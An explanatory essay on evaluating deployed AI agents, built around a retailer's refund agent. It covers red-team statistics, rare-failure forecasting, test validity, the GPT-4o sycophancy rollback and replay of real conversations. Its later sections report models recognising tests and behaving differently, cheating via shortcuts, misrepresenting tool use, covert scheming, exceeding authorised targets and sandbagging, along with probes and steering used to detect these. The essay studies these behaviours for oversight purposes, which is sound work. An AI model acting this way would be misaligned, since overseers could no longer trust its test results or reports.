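The probabilities in these examples are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate $q_1$, testers need a positive control, which is an agent they know has the weakness. The retailer could make one by removing the refund rules from a copy of its agent, then asking the team to attack both versions without telling them which is which. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the weakness. An estimate from a control will also be too high if the real agent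 behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. Estimating $q_0$ is even harder, because testers need agents they know are acceptable.

Testers must also count each campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. If an expert sends the agent a hundred messages, each based on the agent's previous reply, counting them as a hundred independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A second trial requires a fresh start, preferably by someone else.

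### Extrapolating to rare failures

A clean run shows only that nothing went wrong, not how close the agent came to failing. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same ticket can lead to a correct refund one time and a wrong one the next. The retailer can estimate a ticket's elicitation probability, the chance that it will produce the failure, by running it many times. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* starts from the highest of these probabilities.

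As an invented example, suppose the failure is sending one customer another customer's address. The highest elicitation probability is 0.00002 among ten test tickets, 0.0001 among a hundred and 0.0005 among a thousand, so it rises fivefold with each tenfold increase in tickets. If this pattern continues, the worst of a million tickets will have a probability of $0.0005 \times 5^3 = 0.0625$, or about one in sixteen. A tester who ran each of the thousand tickets once would most likely have seen no failures and had no warning of this.

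The method replaces straight-line guesses like this one with extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample grow with the sample's size. Its forecasts depend on the assumption that the same growth continues far beyond the sample. The paper lists checks it omitted, such as how well the chosen distribution fits and whether the test set captures the most dangerous queries. The forecasts also came without uncertainty estimates, so a developer using one would not know how far off it might be.

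The paper suggests building test sets from past use or small trials, then updating the forecasts after release with the queries users send. The retailer could then watch the highest elicitation probability among live tickets and restrict the agent if it rose too quickly. This would help with failures that gradually become more likely. It would give no warning of a new kind of ticket that triggers the failure almost every time, because the data behind the retailer's forecast would have included nothing like it.

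Red-teaming, which searches directly for harmful inputs, might uncover such a ticket before a customer sends it, but it would not show how often customers will send one. The paper treats forecasting and searching as methods with different assumptions, and suggests that developers weigh one against the other when deciding whether to deploy.

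## Do test results predict behaviour in use?

A bound on the agent's failure rate in tests limits its failure rate in use only if passing a test ticket means the same thing as passing a real one. It may not if the grader checks the wrong thing, the test tickets differ from real ones, or customers react to the agent in ways the tests didn't reproduce. A company can look for these problems by comparing its test results with what later happened in use.

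### Construct, external and predictive validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of using health spending as a measure of health need. People with poor access to care may spend little even when they are very ill, so a system could predict spending accurately and still underestimate what these patients need. Tests of systems that look for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs have a better claim to construct validity, because the disease has visible signs and eye specialists can grade the same photographs.

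External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. The eye-disease systems did well on stored photographs, but a clinic with blurrier pictures or different patients would need further evidence. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, define external validity as the probability that two independent repetitions of a study give results within a chosen distance of each other. What counts as close depends on the question. If a chess test ranks three language models, a reader may care only whether the same model comes first on new positions, or may care about the whole order. The definition covers only the range of conditions that the researchers sample from, so it can't show what would happen outside it.

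Predictive validity is how well test results have been shown to forecast outcomes in use. An employer could check it for a hiring test by comparing employees' scores when they applied with how long they stayed in the job. Mukundan and colleagues warn that even accurate predictions would not make the test a measure of diligence, because people also leave over working conditions or better offers.

The retailer mostly needs predictive validity. A test that reliably predicted wrong refunds would be useful whatever property it measured. But knowing what the test measures helps the retailer judge when its predictions will fail. If the scores predict wrong refunds only because both depend on how well the agent reads English, the predictions will be poor for customers who write in Catalan.

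### The evaluation gap and a science of evaluation

Pre-release tests don't reliably show how useful or risky an AI system will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They report that reliable testing has become harder, partly because models more often exploit loopholes in tests or distinguish tests from real use. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

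In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose to narrow the gap between test results and behaviour in use by learning from industries that already test their products well. They recommend measuring performance in real conditions, continuing to improve the measures, and building institutions to carry out the evaluations.

Drug companies test in stages before release, but some side effects appear only in wider use. Researchers discovered, with the help of a public database of vaccine reports, that COVID-19 vaccination could cause inflammation of the heart muscle. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted their dosage advice for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17. By contrast, fewer than 6% of the evaluations of generative AI published by December 2023 accounted for how people interact with the system.

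Weidinger and colleagues suggest that AI developers compare the results of tests before release with what monitoring finds afterwards. If users often misunderstand computer code that passed every test, for example, developers could start testing whether the code is easy to read. Measures of car safety also improved over time. The industry first concentrated on drivers' mistakes and later on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and European regulators then added the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Better measurement can also improve people's understanding of what they are measuring. Early thermometers gave different readings, which led scientists to build better ones, and the attempts to calibrate them led to a deeper understanding of temperature.

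Institutions matter because testing is expensive and someone has to enforce the standards. Running HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone, even though two companies waived theirs. Cars in the United States have an enforcer, a federal agency that monitors safety and can have defective vehicles recalled.

The comparison with older industries is reasonable, but the retailer still needs to know how confident it should be that customers will be better off if a change to its agent raises the test score by three points.

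### Learning from past changes

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, offers a way to answer whether test results predict behaviour in use without a theory of the model. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, uses a customer-support agent as his running example. A company keeps changing the agent's instructions, search tools or underlying model. For each change it can run an offline test, which scores a sample of replies, or an A/B test, a live trial that randomly assigns customers to the old or the new version. The offline test measures the share of replies that resolve the ticket correctly under the company's policy. The real outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without being passed to an employee and who don't come back within seven days.

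Each past change that was tested both offline and in real use gives two numbers, how much the offline score moved and how much the real outcome moved. Trial-level surrogacy is how well the first predicts the second across many changes. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers would like to judge a treatment by a quick measurement instead of waiting to see who survives. They have to check that the measurement predicts survival, because some heart drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

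Developers usually validate a test in other ways, for example by checking that an automated grader agrees with human graders, or that the test ranks models as people do. Schultzberg argues that neither check shows whether improving the score will improve results for customers.

Suppose a new change moves the offline score by $x$ points, and let $\tau_Y$ be its unknown effect on the real outcome. The company chooses a risk limit $\alpha$, such as 10%, and follows a rule:

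- Release the change ("ship") if $\Pr(\tau_Y \le 0 \mid x)$, the chance that it brings no real benefit, is at most $\alpha$.
- Drop it ("kill") if $\Pr(\tau_Y > 0 \mid x)$, the chance that it does bring a benefit, is at most $\alpha$.
- Otherwise, run a live trial ("test").

To calculate these chances, Schultzberg assumes that the two effects follow a joint normal distribution across changes. Then

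$$\Pr(\tau_Y \le 0 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}\right), \quad m = \mu_Y + \frac{\Omega_{SY}}{\Omega_{SS}+\sigma_S^2}\,(x-\mu_S), \quad v = \Omega_{YY} - \frac{\Omega_{SY}^2}{\Omega_{SS}+\sigma_S^2}.$$

Here $m$ is the predicted real effect, $v$ is the variance that remains around that prediction, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The effects on the offline score and the real outcome have means $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$, variances $\Omega_{SS}$ and $\Omega_{YY}$, and covariance $\Omega_{SY}$. The variance of the offline test's measurement error is $\sigma_S^2$.

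In his illustration, past changes raised the offline score by 0.5 points on average, with a variance of 4, and the real outcome by 0.05 points, with a variance of 0.09. The offline test has a standard error of 1 point. The true $R^2$, the share of the variation in real effects that the effects on the offline score explain, is 0.6, so the covariance is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 4 \times 0.09} \approx 0.465$. For a measured gain of 3 points,

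$$m = 0.05 + \frac{0.465}{5} \times 2.5 \approx 0.282, \qquad \sqrt{v} = \sqrt{0.09 - \frac{0.216}{5}} \approx 0.216,$$

and the chance of no real benefit is $\Phi(-1.31)$, or about 9.6%. Without an offline test, the chance would be about 43%, so the test is informative. But the predicted improvement is only 0.28 percentage points, less than a tenth of the gain in the score. To get the risk down to 5%, the company would need a measured gain of 3.79 points.

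| Risk limit | Gain needed to release | Changes released | Changes dropped | Changes sent to a live trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.92 points | 26.3% | 13.2% | 60.5% |
| 10% | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 5% | 3.79 points | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |

Even a test that explains 60% of the variation in real effects would replace only about one in five live trials at a 10% risk limit.

### Noise, biased graders and headlines

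The company will not observe an $R^2$ of 0.6 in its records, because it measures both effects with error. In the illustration, the offline test's error variance is 1, compared with a true variance of 4. Live trials have a standard error of 0.3 points, so their error variance is 0.09, as large as the true variance of the real effects. The observed $R^2$ tends towards

$$\frac{4}{4+1} \times \frac{0.09}{0.09+0.09} \times 0.6 = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24.$$

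A company that saw an $R^2$ of 0.24 might discard a useful test. To correct for this, Schultzberg subtracts the known error variances from the observed ones before calculating $R^2$. The correction works well on average but needs many past changes. He simulated companies with 200 past changes and a 5% limit on the share of released changes that brought no benefit. That share was about 3% overall, but it was above 5% for 13% of the companies.

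Collecting more data will not remove a grader's bias. Suppose a language model grades the replies. It passes 90% of the good replies from the old agent but only 87% of those from the new one, perhaps because it was trained on less text in that style, and it wrongly passes 5% of the bad replies from either. If the share of good replies rises from 63% to 65%, the measured pass rate still falls from 58.55% to 58.3%. The company could detect the bias by having people grade a sample of replies from both versions.

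Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. He used 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the real outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but after correction the $R^2$ was only 0.023. At a 10% risk limit, the rule required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent all 183 changes to a live trial.

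This result shows that the rule can detect a precise test with little predictive value. Schultzberg deliberately chose a test of clarity and an outcome that depends on curiosity, so the result isn't evidence that offline tests generally fail. But the successful cases in the paper are all simulated, so we don't yet know how often a real company's tests are good enough to replace live trials.

### Will the next change resemble the past ones?

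The calculation depends on the assumption that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. This assumption justifies using the method in a particular company's case, so the company has to defend it with what it knows about its changes. For example, a history of small edits to the agent's instructions would be poor evidence about replacing the underlying model.

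Combining different kinds of change to get more data can be seriously misleading. If edits to the instructions usually lower both the offline score and the real outcome a little, while new models usually raise both, high scores will go with good outcomes across the combined data, even if the score doesn't predict the outcome within either group. In Schultzberg's example, $R^2$ is 0 within each group but 0.81 in the combined data. In a related simulation, a company applied a rule learned from combined data to a group in which the score predicted almost nothing. Of the changes it released, 10.6% brought no benefit, about twice its limit of 5%.

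A company that uses the rule to release high-scoring changes without a live trial doesn't learn whether those changes help, so it also loses evidence about whether the rule works. If test scores stop predicting live results for those changes, the remaining trials may not reveal the problem. Schultzberg therefore recommends running live trials on a random sample of the changes that the rule would release.

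The method has a more basic limitation for the retailer because wrong refunds are rare. Live trials can measure how many tickets the agent resolves, but a trial would need about 124,000 tickets per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a change had halved a wrong-refund rate of 0.03%. At one million tickets a year, the retailer could run about four such trials annually, so it would take 50 years to build a history of 200 changes. It could study a more common outcome, such as refunds that employees query, but would then need evidence that changes in that outcome predict changes in wrong refunds.

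### Do rankings survive a change of tasks?

A retailer choosing between two agents may care more about which is better than about their exact failure rates. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that test designers should check whether rankings carry over to new tasks. It discusses a competition in which 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked the entries on public tasks and again on hidden ones. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 1 if the order stays the same, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if the order reverses.

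For planning, the correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69 across 20 teams, so the public ranking was a fair guide. For carrying out the work, it was −0.13 across 13 teams. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, which rules out close agreement, but the public ranking could have been anything from moderately useful to misleading. Scores were less stable than ranks, and even in planning they fell by an average of 11.3 points on the hidden tasks.

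Patel and colleagues also cite a comparison of six sets of agent tasks, in which the correlation between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. These studies test external validity, but the hidden tasks were still test tasks. Even a high correlation, though encouraging, wouldn't have shown that the best agent in the competition would also be the best in a factory.

Hiding the tasks makes it harder for developers to tune their agents to the test, but may not always make scores more informative. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI market and found that hiding the tasks narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test with real data.

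Patel and colleagues suggest a more demanding check, which is to rank agents on some types of equipment and see whether the order holds for a type left out, or for tasks reworded without changing their meaning. The retailer could easily run a similar check on its tickets. If the agent that does better on routine tickets also does better on disputes and reworded messages, the retailer has more reason to expect it to do better on next year's tickets.

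### Records collected for another purpose

Records from real use can be just as misleading as test results if they were collected for a different purpose. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines reports that American regulators require from companies with driverless cars. California long required companies testing such cars to report disengagements, occasions when the automated system stopped driving, for example because the safety driver took over. A low rate of disengagements may not mean that a car is safe, since it could also result from testing on quiet roads or telling drivers to intervene less often. The state's motor vehicle department says that the reports are not meant for comparing companies.

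Federal crash reports cover actual crashes, but they don't include the distance each company drove, and several reports may describe the same crash. A company that drives ten times as far will probably have more crashes even if its cars are safer. The studies of Waymo's cars are stronger evidence because they compare crashes with miles driven. But Waymo holds the detailed mileage records and has an interest in the result, so Lin and colleagues call for open methods and independent replication where possible.

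The paper proposes an "evaluation contract", which states the conditions that operating data must meet before anyone uses it to compare systems. The recorded event must reflect the ability in question, the systems must have had known opportunities to fail, they must have worked in comparable conditions, and the operators must have recorded events in the same way. The paper offers no new data, but these conditions apply directly when a vendor tells the retailer that its agent causes only 40 complaints a month. The retailer should ask how many tickets the agent handled, what kinds they were, and whether the vendor counted wrong refunds that nobody complained about.

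### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Running a live trial with its own users does not always spare a company these difficulties. OpenAI ran one in April 2025 before updating GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed account.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, meaning trying to please users even when this is bad for them.

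Before release, the new version generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, including the tests of behaviour. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems.

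OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which raised concerns about users' mental health and emotional dependence on it. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

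The live trial had measured whether people liked the answers soon after reading them. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The trial also counted thumbs-up ratings. If training on such ratings had taught the model to please people, the trial was unlikely to reveal that it pleased them too much.

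Schultzberg's rule would not have solved this problem. If the company's "real outcome" is user approval, an offline test that predicts approval perfectly will lead it to choose a sycophantic model. The retailer would make the same mistake if it judged its agent by customer ratings, because customers who receive refunds they aren't entitled to will probably rate it highly.

The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the experts (Willison, 2025). OpenAI acknowledged that it should have paid closer attention to the experts. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence is qualitative, and to offer some new versions first to users who volunteer to give feedback.

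This seems sensible, but one case doesn't show how much weight such impressions deserve. OpenAI did not report how often its experts feel uneasy about models that turn out well. If they feel uneasy about most such models, their unease about this one was weak evidence, just as a successful attack means little if the red team also breaks most acceptable agents. A company could find out how reliable its experts' impressions are by having them write down specific predictions before each release and checking them afterwards.

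### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI researchers have since tested formal predictions of this kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from which software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write a reply to replace the old model's. An automated grader then counts how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers use these rates as forecasts and check them after release by applying the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

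The main trial concerned GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, but they used a method they had improved after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

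The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the true rate of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7. This is good evidence that a random sample of real use can forecast ordinary behaviour better than a set of difficult prompts.

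For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared replay with a simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score over all 20 was no better. Where rates changed substantially, replay was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Those cases matter most for a decision, but no one knows before release which they will be. The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale over 60 forecasts, is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently far more common than others, and even a forecast of no change would reflect that.

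The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as real use. Much of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

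The retailer would have the same difficulty if it replayed last March's tickets. Its order database would show that an employee had already paid the refund, so the new agent might correctly refuse to pay it again, and the retailer would learn nothing about what the agent would have done in March. The retailer would need to restore each order record to its earlier state. *PEAR* (2026) describes another solution in an industrial search system. Promising changes that pass a test on stored requests then receive copies of live requests, known as shadow traffic, so they work with current data. The retailer could let a new agent read tickets as they arrive, block its payments, and compare its decisions with the employees'.

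Neither method shows how customers would respond to the new agent. Williams and colleagues replay only one answer at a time, and the earlier part of each conversation contains the old model's replies. In early experiments, they found no clear improvement from simulating more turns. But a customer who discovers that the agent gives in after a third complaint may complain three times, and old conversations with employees would not contain that behaviour. The forecasts will also appear accurate if the grader misses the same kind of misbehaviour before and after release.

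In OpenAI's experiments, the method also could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The company still uses red-teaming and targeted tests to look for such rare failures.

Outside evaluators have less data because, as OpenAI acknowledges, real conversations are private and usually only the developer can use them. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The retailer is better placed than most outsiders because it has its own tickets. With customers' permission, or after removing their personal details, it can replay these tickets with any vendor's model. It can then save the forecasts and compare them with the refunds the agent later pays.

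## What if the system behaves differently when it is tested?

Replaying old tickets, like the other tests described so far, assumes that the agent treats a test ticket as it would a real one. Durand could safely make the same assumption about propellers, because a propeller does not change its behaviour when it is tested. A language model's answer depends on its whole input, which may include signs of a test, such as an invented customer name or an order database with only six orders. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not its behaviour changes.

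If the system does behave differently when tested, more tests of the same kind add little. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of test tickets as tests and never pays a wrong refund on those, but pays one on 1% of all other tickets. Its failure rate in tests will be $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1\% = 0.1\%$. A larger test will only measure that 0.1% more precisely. The retailer will expect 1,000 wrong refunds a year and get about 10,000.

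The retailer can add garbled messages to a test that lacks them, but it can't as easily add tickets that aren't part of a test. Even a random sample of real tickets, the best system-specific evidence so far, may not show how the system behaves in real use. The tickets can be representative while the database around them is obviously a copy, which could let the system recognise the test.

Ordinary machines have had this problem too. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and an inspector could not find it by reading the code.

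### A limit on what outputs can show

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a theorem about this kind of situation. It compares a safe agent with an unsafe one whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition. The condition holds for at most a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and at least a share $\delta$ of inputs in use. When it doesn't hold, the two agents' outputs are indistinguishable. When it does, they are completely different, so a single such input would expose the unsafe agent. The tester sees only outputs, draws $m$ inputs independently from the test conditions, and has no sample of real use. For any method of estimating the failure rate in use, the expected error for at least one of the two agents is then at least

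$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m,$$

where $L$ is the difference the condition makes to the average harm per input, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the condition holds for 1 in 10,000 test tickets and 1 in 10 real ones, and the unsafe agent always pays a wrong refund when it holds. The safe agent never does, so $L = 1$. If the retailer runs 1,000 test tickets, the probability that the condition never holds is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%, and in that case both agents get a perfect score. The rule of three would then put the failure rate at no more than 0.3%, but the unsafe agent's rate in use is 10%. By the theorem, the expected error is at least $0.025 \times 0.905$, or about 2.3 percentage points, for at least one of the agents. This bound is conservative, because when the results are identical, the retailer's best guess is 5%, which is five points off for either agent.

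The retailer would need about 30,000 test tickets for a 95% chance of including at least one that meets the condition. If the condition never holds in tests, $\varepsilon$ is zero and no test ticket will meet it, however many the retailer runs.

The theorem does not show that actual models contain such conditions, as Srivastava acknowledges. It also gives no probability that a particular agent is the unsafe one. The hidden condition need not involve recognising a test. In one of the paper's examples, developers have rarely tested a self-driving car in snow, and someone then buys it in a snowy region. Those developers know about snow and can test the car in it.

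The result is also far weaker against testers who choose their own inputs, as red teams do. The lower limit for them is $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, about a thousand times smaller in the retailer's case. The paper gets a large gap against such testers only by assuming that something in the deployed setting holds a cryptographic secret that they lack. So the theorem is a good reason not to treat clean outputs as proof of safety, but whether the retailer should worry about its own agent depends on what real models do.

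### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models a set of 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

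Those models are now old. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 transcripts, and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families they tested, the newest model scored highest. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the difference between 0.83 in the earlier study and 0.89 in this one doesn't measure progress. The choice of questions alone could change a model's score by up to 0.08.

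Both studies asked the models directly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, but it is one only if the model answers honestly, which no one has tested. An AUC also doesn't show how often a model considers the question during ordinary work.

Developers look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested in both its written reasoning and its internal activity, which can produce very different results. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Clear internal signs appeared in 6.8% of turns, but the model also stated its suspicion in only 0.3% of turns, so someone reading only its words would have missed most of these cases. Anthropic nevertheless considered the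 overall rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual cases.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add a certain kind of note to code more often in tests than in real use. When the researchers removed every statement about being tested that they could detect in one model's reasoning, a 7% difference in behaviour remained. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65%. A fall in such statements is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped reacting to tests.

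More models seem to be recognising when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that a research lab found Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

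### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on it vary independently. A high AUC for recognising tests is therefore not enough to discredit a model's test results.

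Some newer models do appear to behave differently when told they are being tested. In November 2026, peralice measured how often two Claude models cheated on a task that offered an improper shortcut, and reported the results in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Adding a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Because nothing else in the prompt changed, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a count of statements in which a model suspects a test. However, the work covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. A model that reacts when told about a test may also not react in the same way when it has to work this out for itself.

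Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, even when they often recognise the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether an agent respects warnings and in roughly similar real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

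Whether a model behaves better or worse when it recognises a test seems to depend on what its reasoning identifies as the test's aim. When the reasoning correctly identified the aim as respect for warnings, the model succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, the model succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The attempts being compared may have differed in other ways, and six models are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the retailer can't simply assume that its agent fails more often in deployment than in tests and add a margin.

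OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that the models that scored better in the test tended to do better in real use. A test that gives the wrong failure rate can therefore still help a buyer choose between two agents.

A big improvement in a single test is harder to interpret. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra may have learned to stay within its limits, or it may have recognised what the test was for, or both. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the lack of failures alongside the findings on evaluation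 awareness. OpenAI had met the same difficulty a year earlier, when *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that extra training had cut covert actions by its o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of cases, but warned that some of the drop might be due to the model getting better at recognising tests.

Ivanov recounts that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was given early access to Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 but gave up on assessing its alignment. Apollo named the model's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not do the assessment properly.

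### Deliberate underperformance

Models may also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises the reasons for sandbagging that Anthropic considered in its 2026 Risk Report. A model might hold back because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because a low score would make its release more likely or its monitoring lighter. People could also instruct it to hold back. The article describes these as possibilities, not as behaviour that Anthropic had observed in its models.

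A model that fails a test may be unable to do the task or unwilling to do it. High scores can also mislead, because some models cheat when they detect that a task is a test, for example by looking for the answers.

The refund agent is unlikely to sandbag on purpose. Still, if the vendor says the agent could not find a way around the refund limit when testers asked it to try, the retailer should not remove the limit from its payment software on that basis.

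### What could restore the evidence

The most direct remedy is to make tests look more like real work. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now builds some tests from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. This assumes that testers know which signs a model uses to recognise a test, and they may be wrong. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in the models it studied depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario looked. More convincing email addresses would then do little to disguise a test that gives the agent a task no customer would want done.

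OpenAI warns that a new generation of models may recognise a test environment as artificial even if the previous generation accepted it as real. It also warns that models can detect a test that replays real conversations if the simulated tools reply inconsistently. The retailer has an advantage here because it can use its own order software in the test instead of a simulation, provided the software runs on a restored copy of the records.

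Researchers can get evidence from inside a model even when it can tell that it is being tested. In all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones by the model's internal activity, with an AUC above 0.7. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity while testing it, and it behaved as it would in use. They had worked out the adjustment from the original model, before this training, so they didn't need an example of the test-specific behaviour to suppress it.

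The method assumes that the adjusted pattern causes the change in behaviour, and that adjusting it changes nothing else that matters. Hua and colleagues could check the result because they had created the habit and knew how the model behaved without signs of a test. Nobody knows this in advance about a commercial model. A retailer that uses the model only through a vendor's service also can't look inside it.

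Srivastava also offers a theorem in favour of internal evidence, but it helps less than it seems to. Suppose a probe detects the hidden condition 90% of the time when it holds and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it doesn't. By the paper's formula, about 1.5 million real tickets and as many test tickets would be enough to estimate the failure rate in use to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But if the retailer had access to real tickets, it could audit the agent's refunds directly, and by a standard bound of the same type, about 18,400 tickets would be enough. The published proof also contains calculations that Srivastava tried and abandoned.

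Observing a system in real use avoids the need to build a test that convincingly imitates real use. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how limited internal use of a new model had revealed kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and strengthened its monitoring before restoring limited access.

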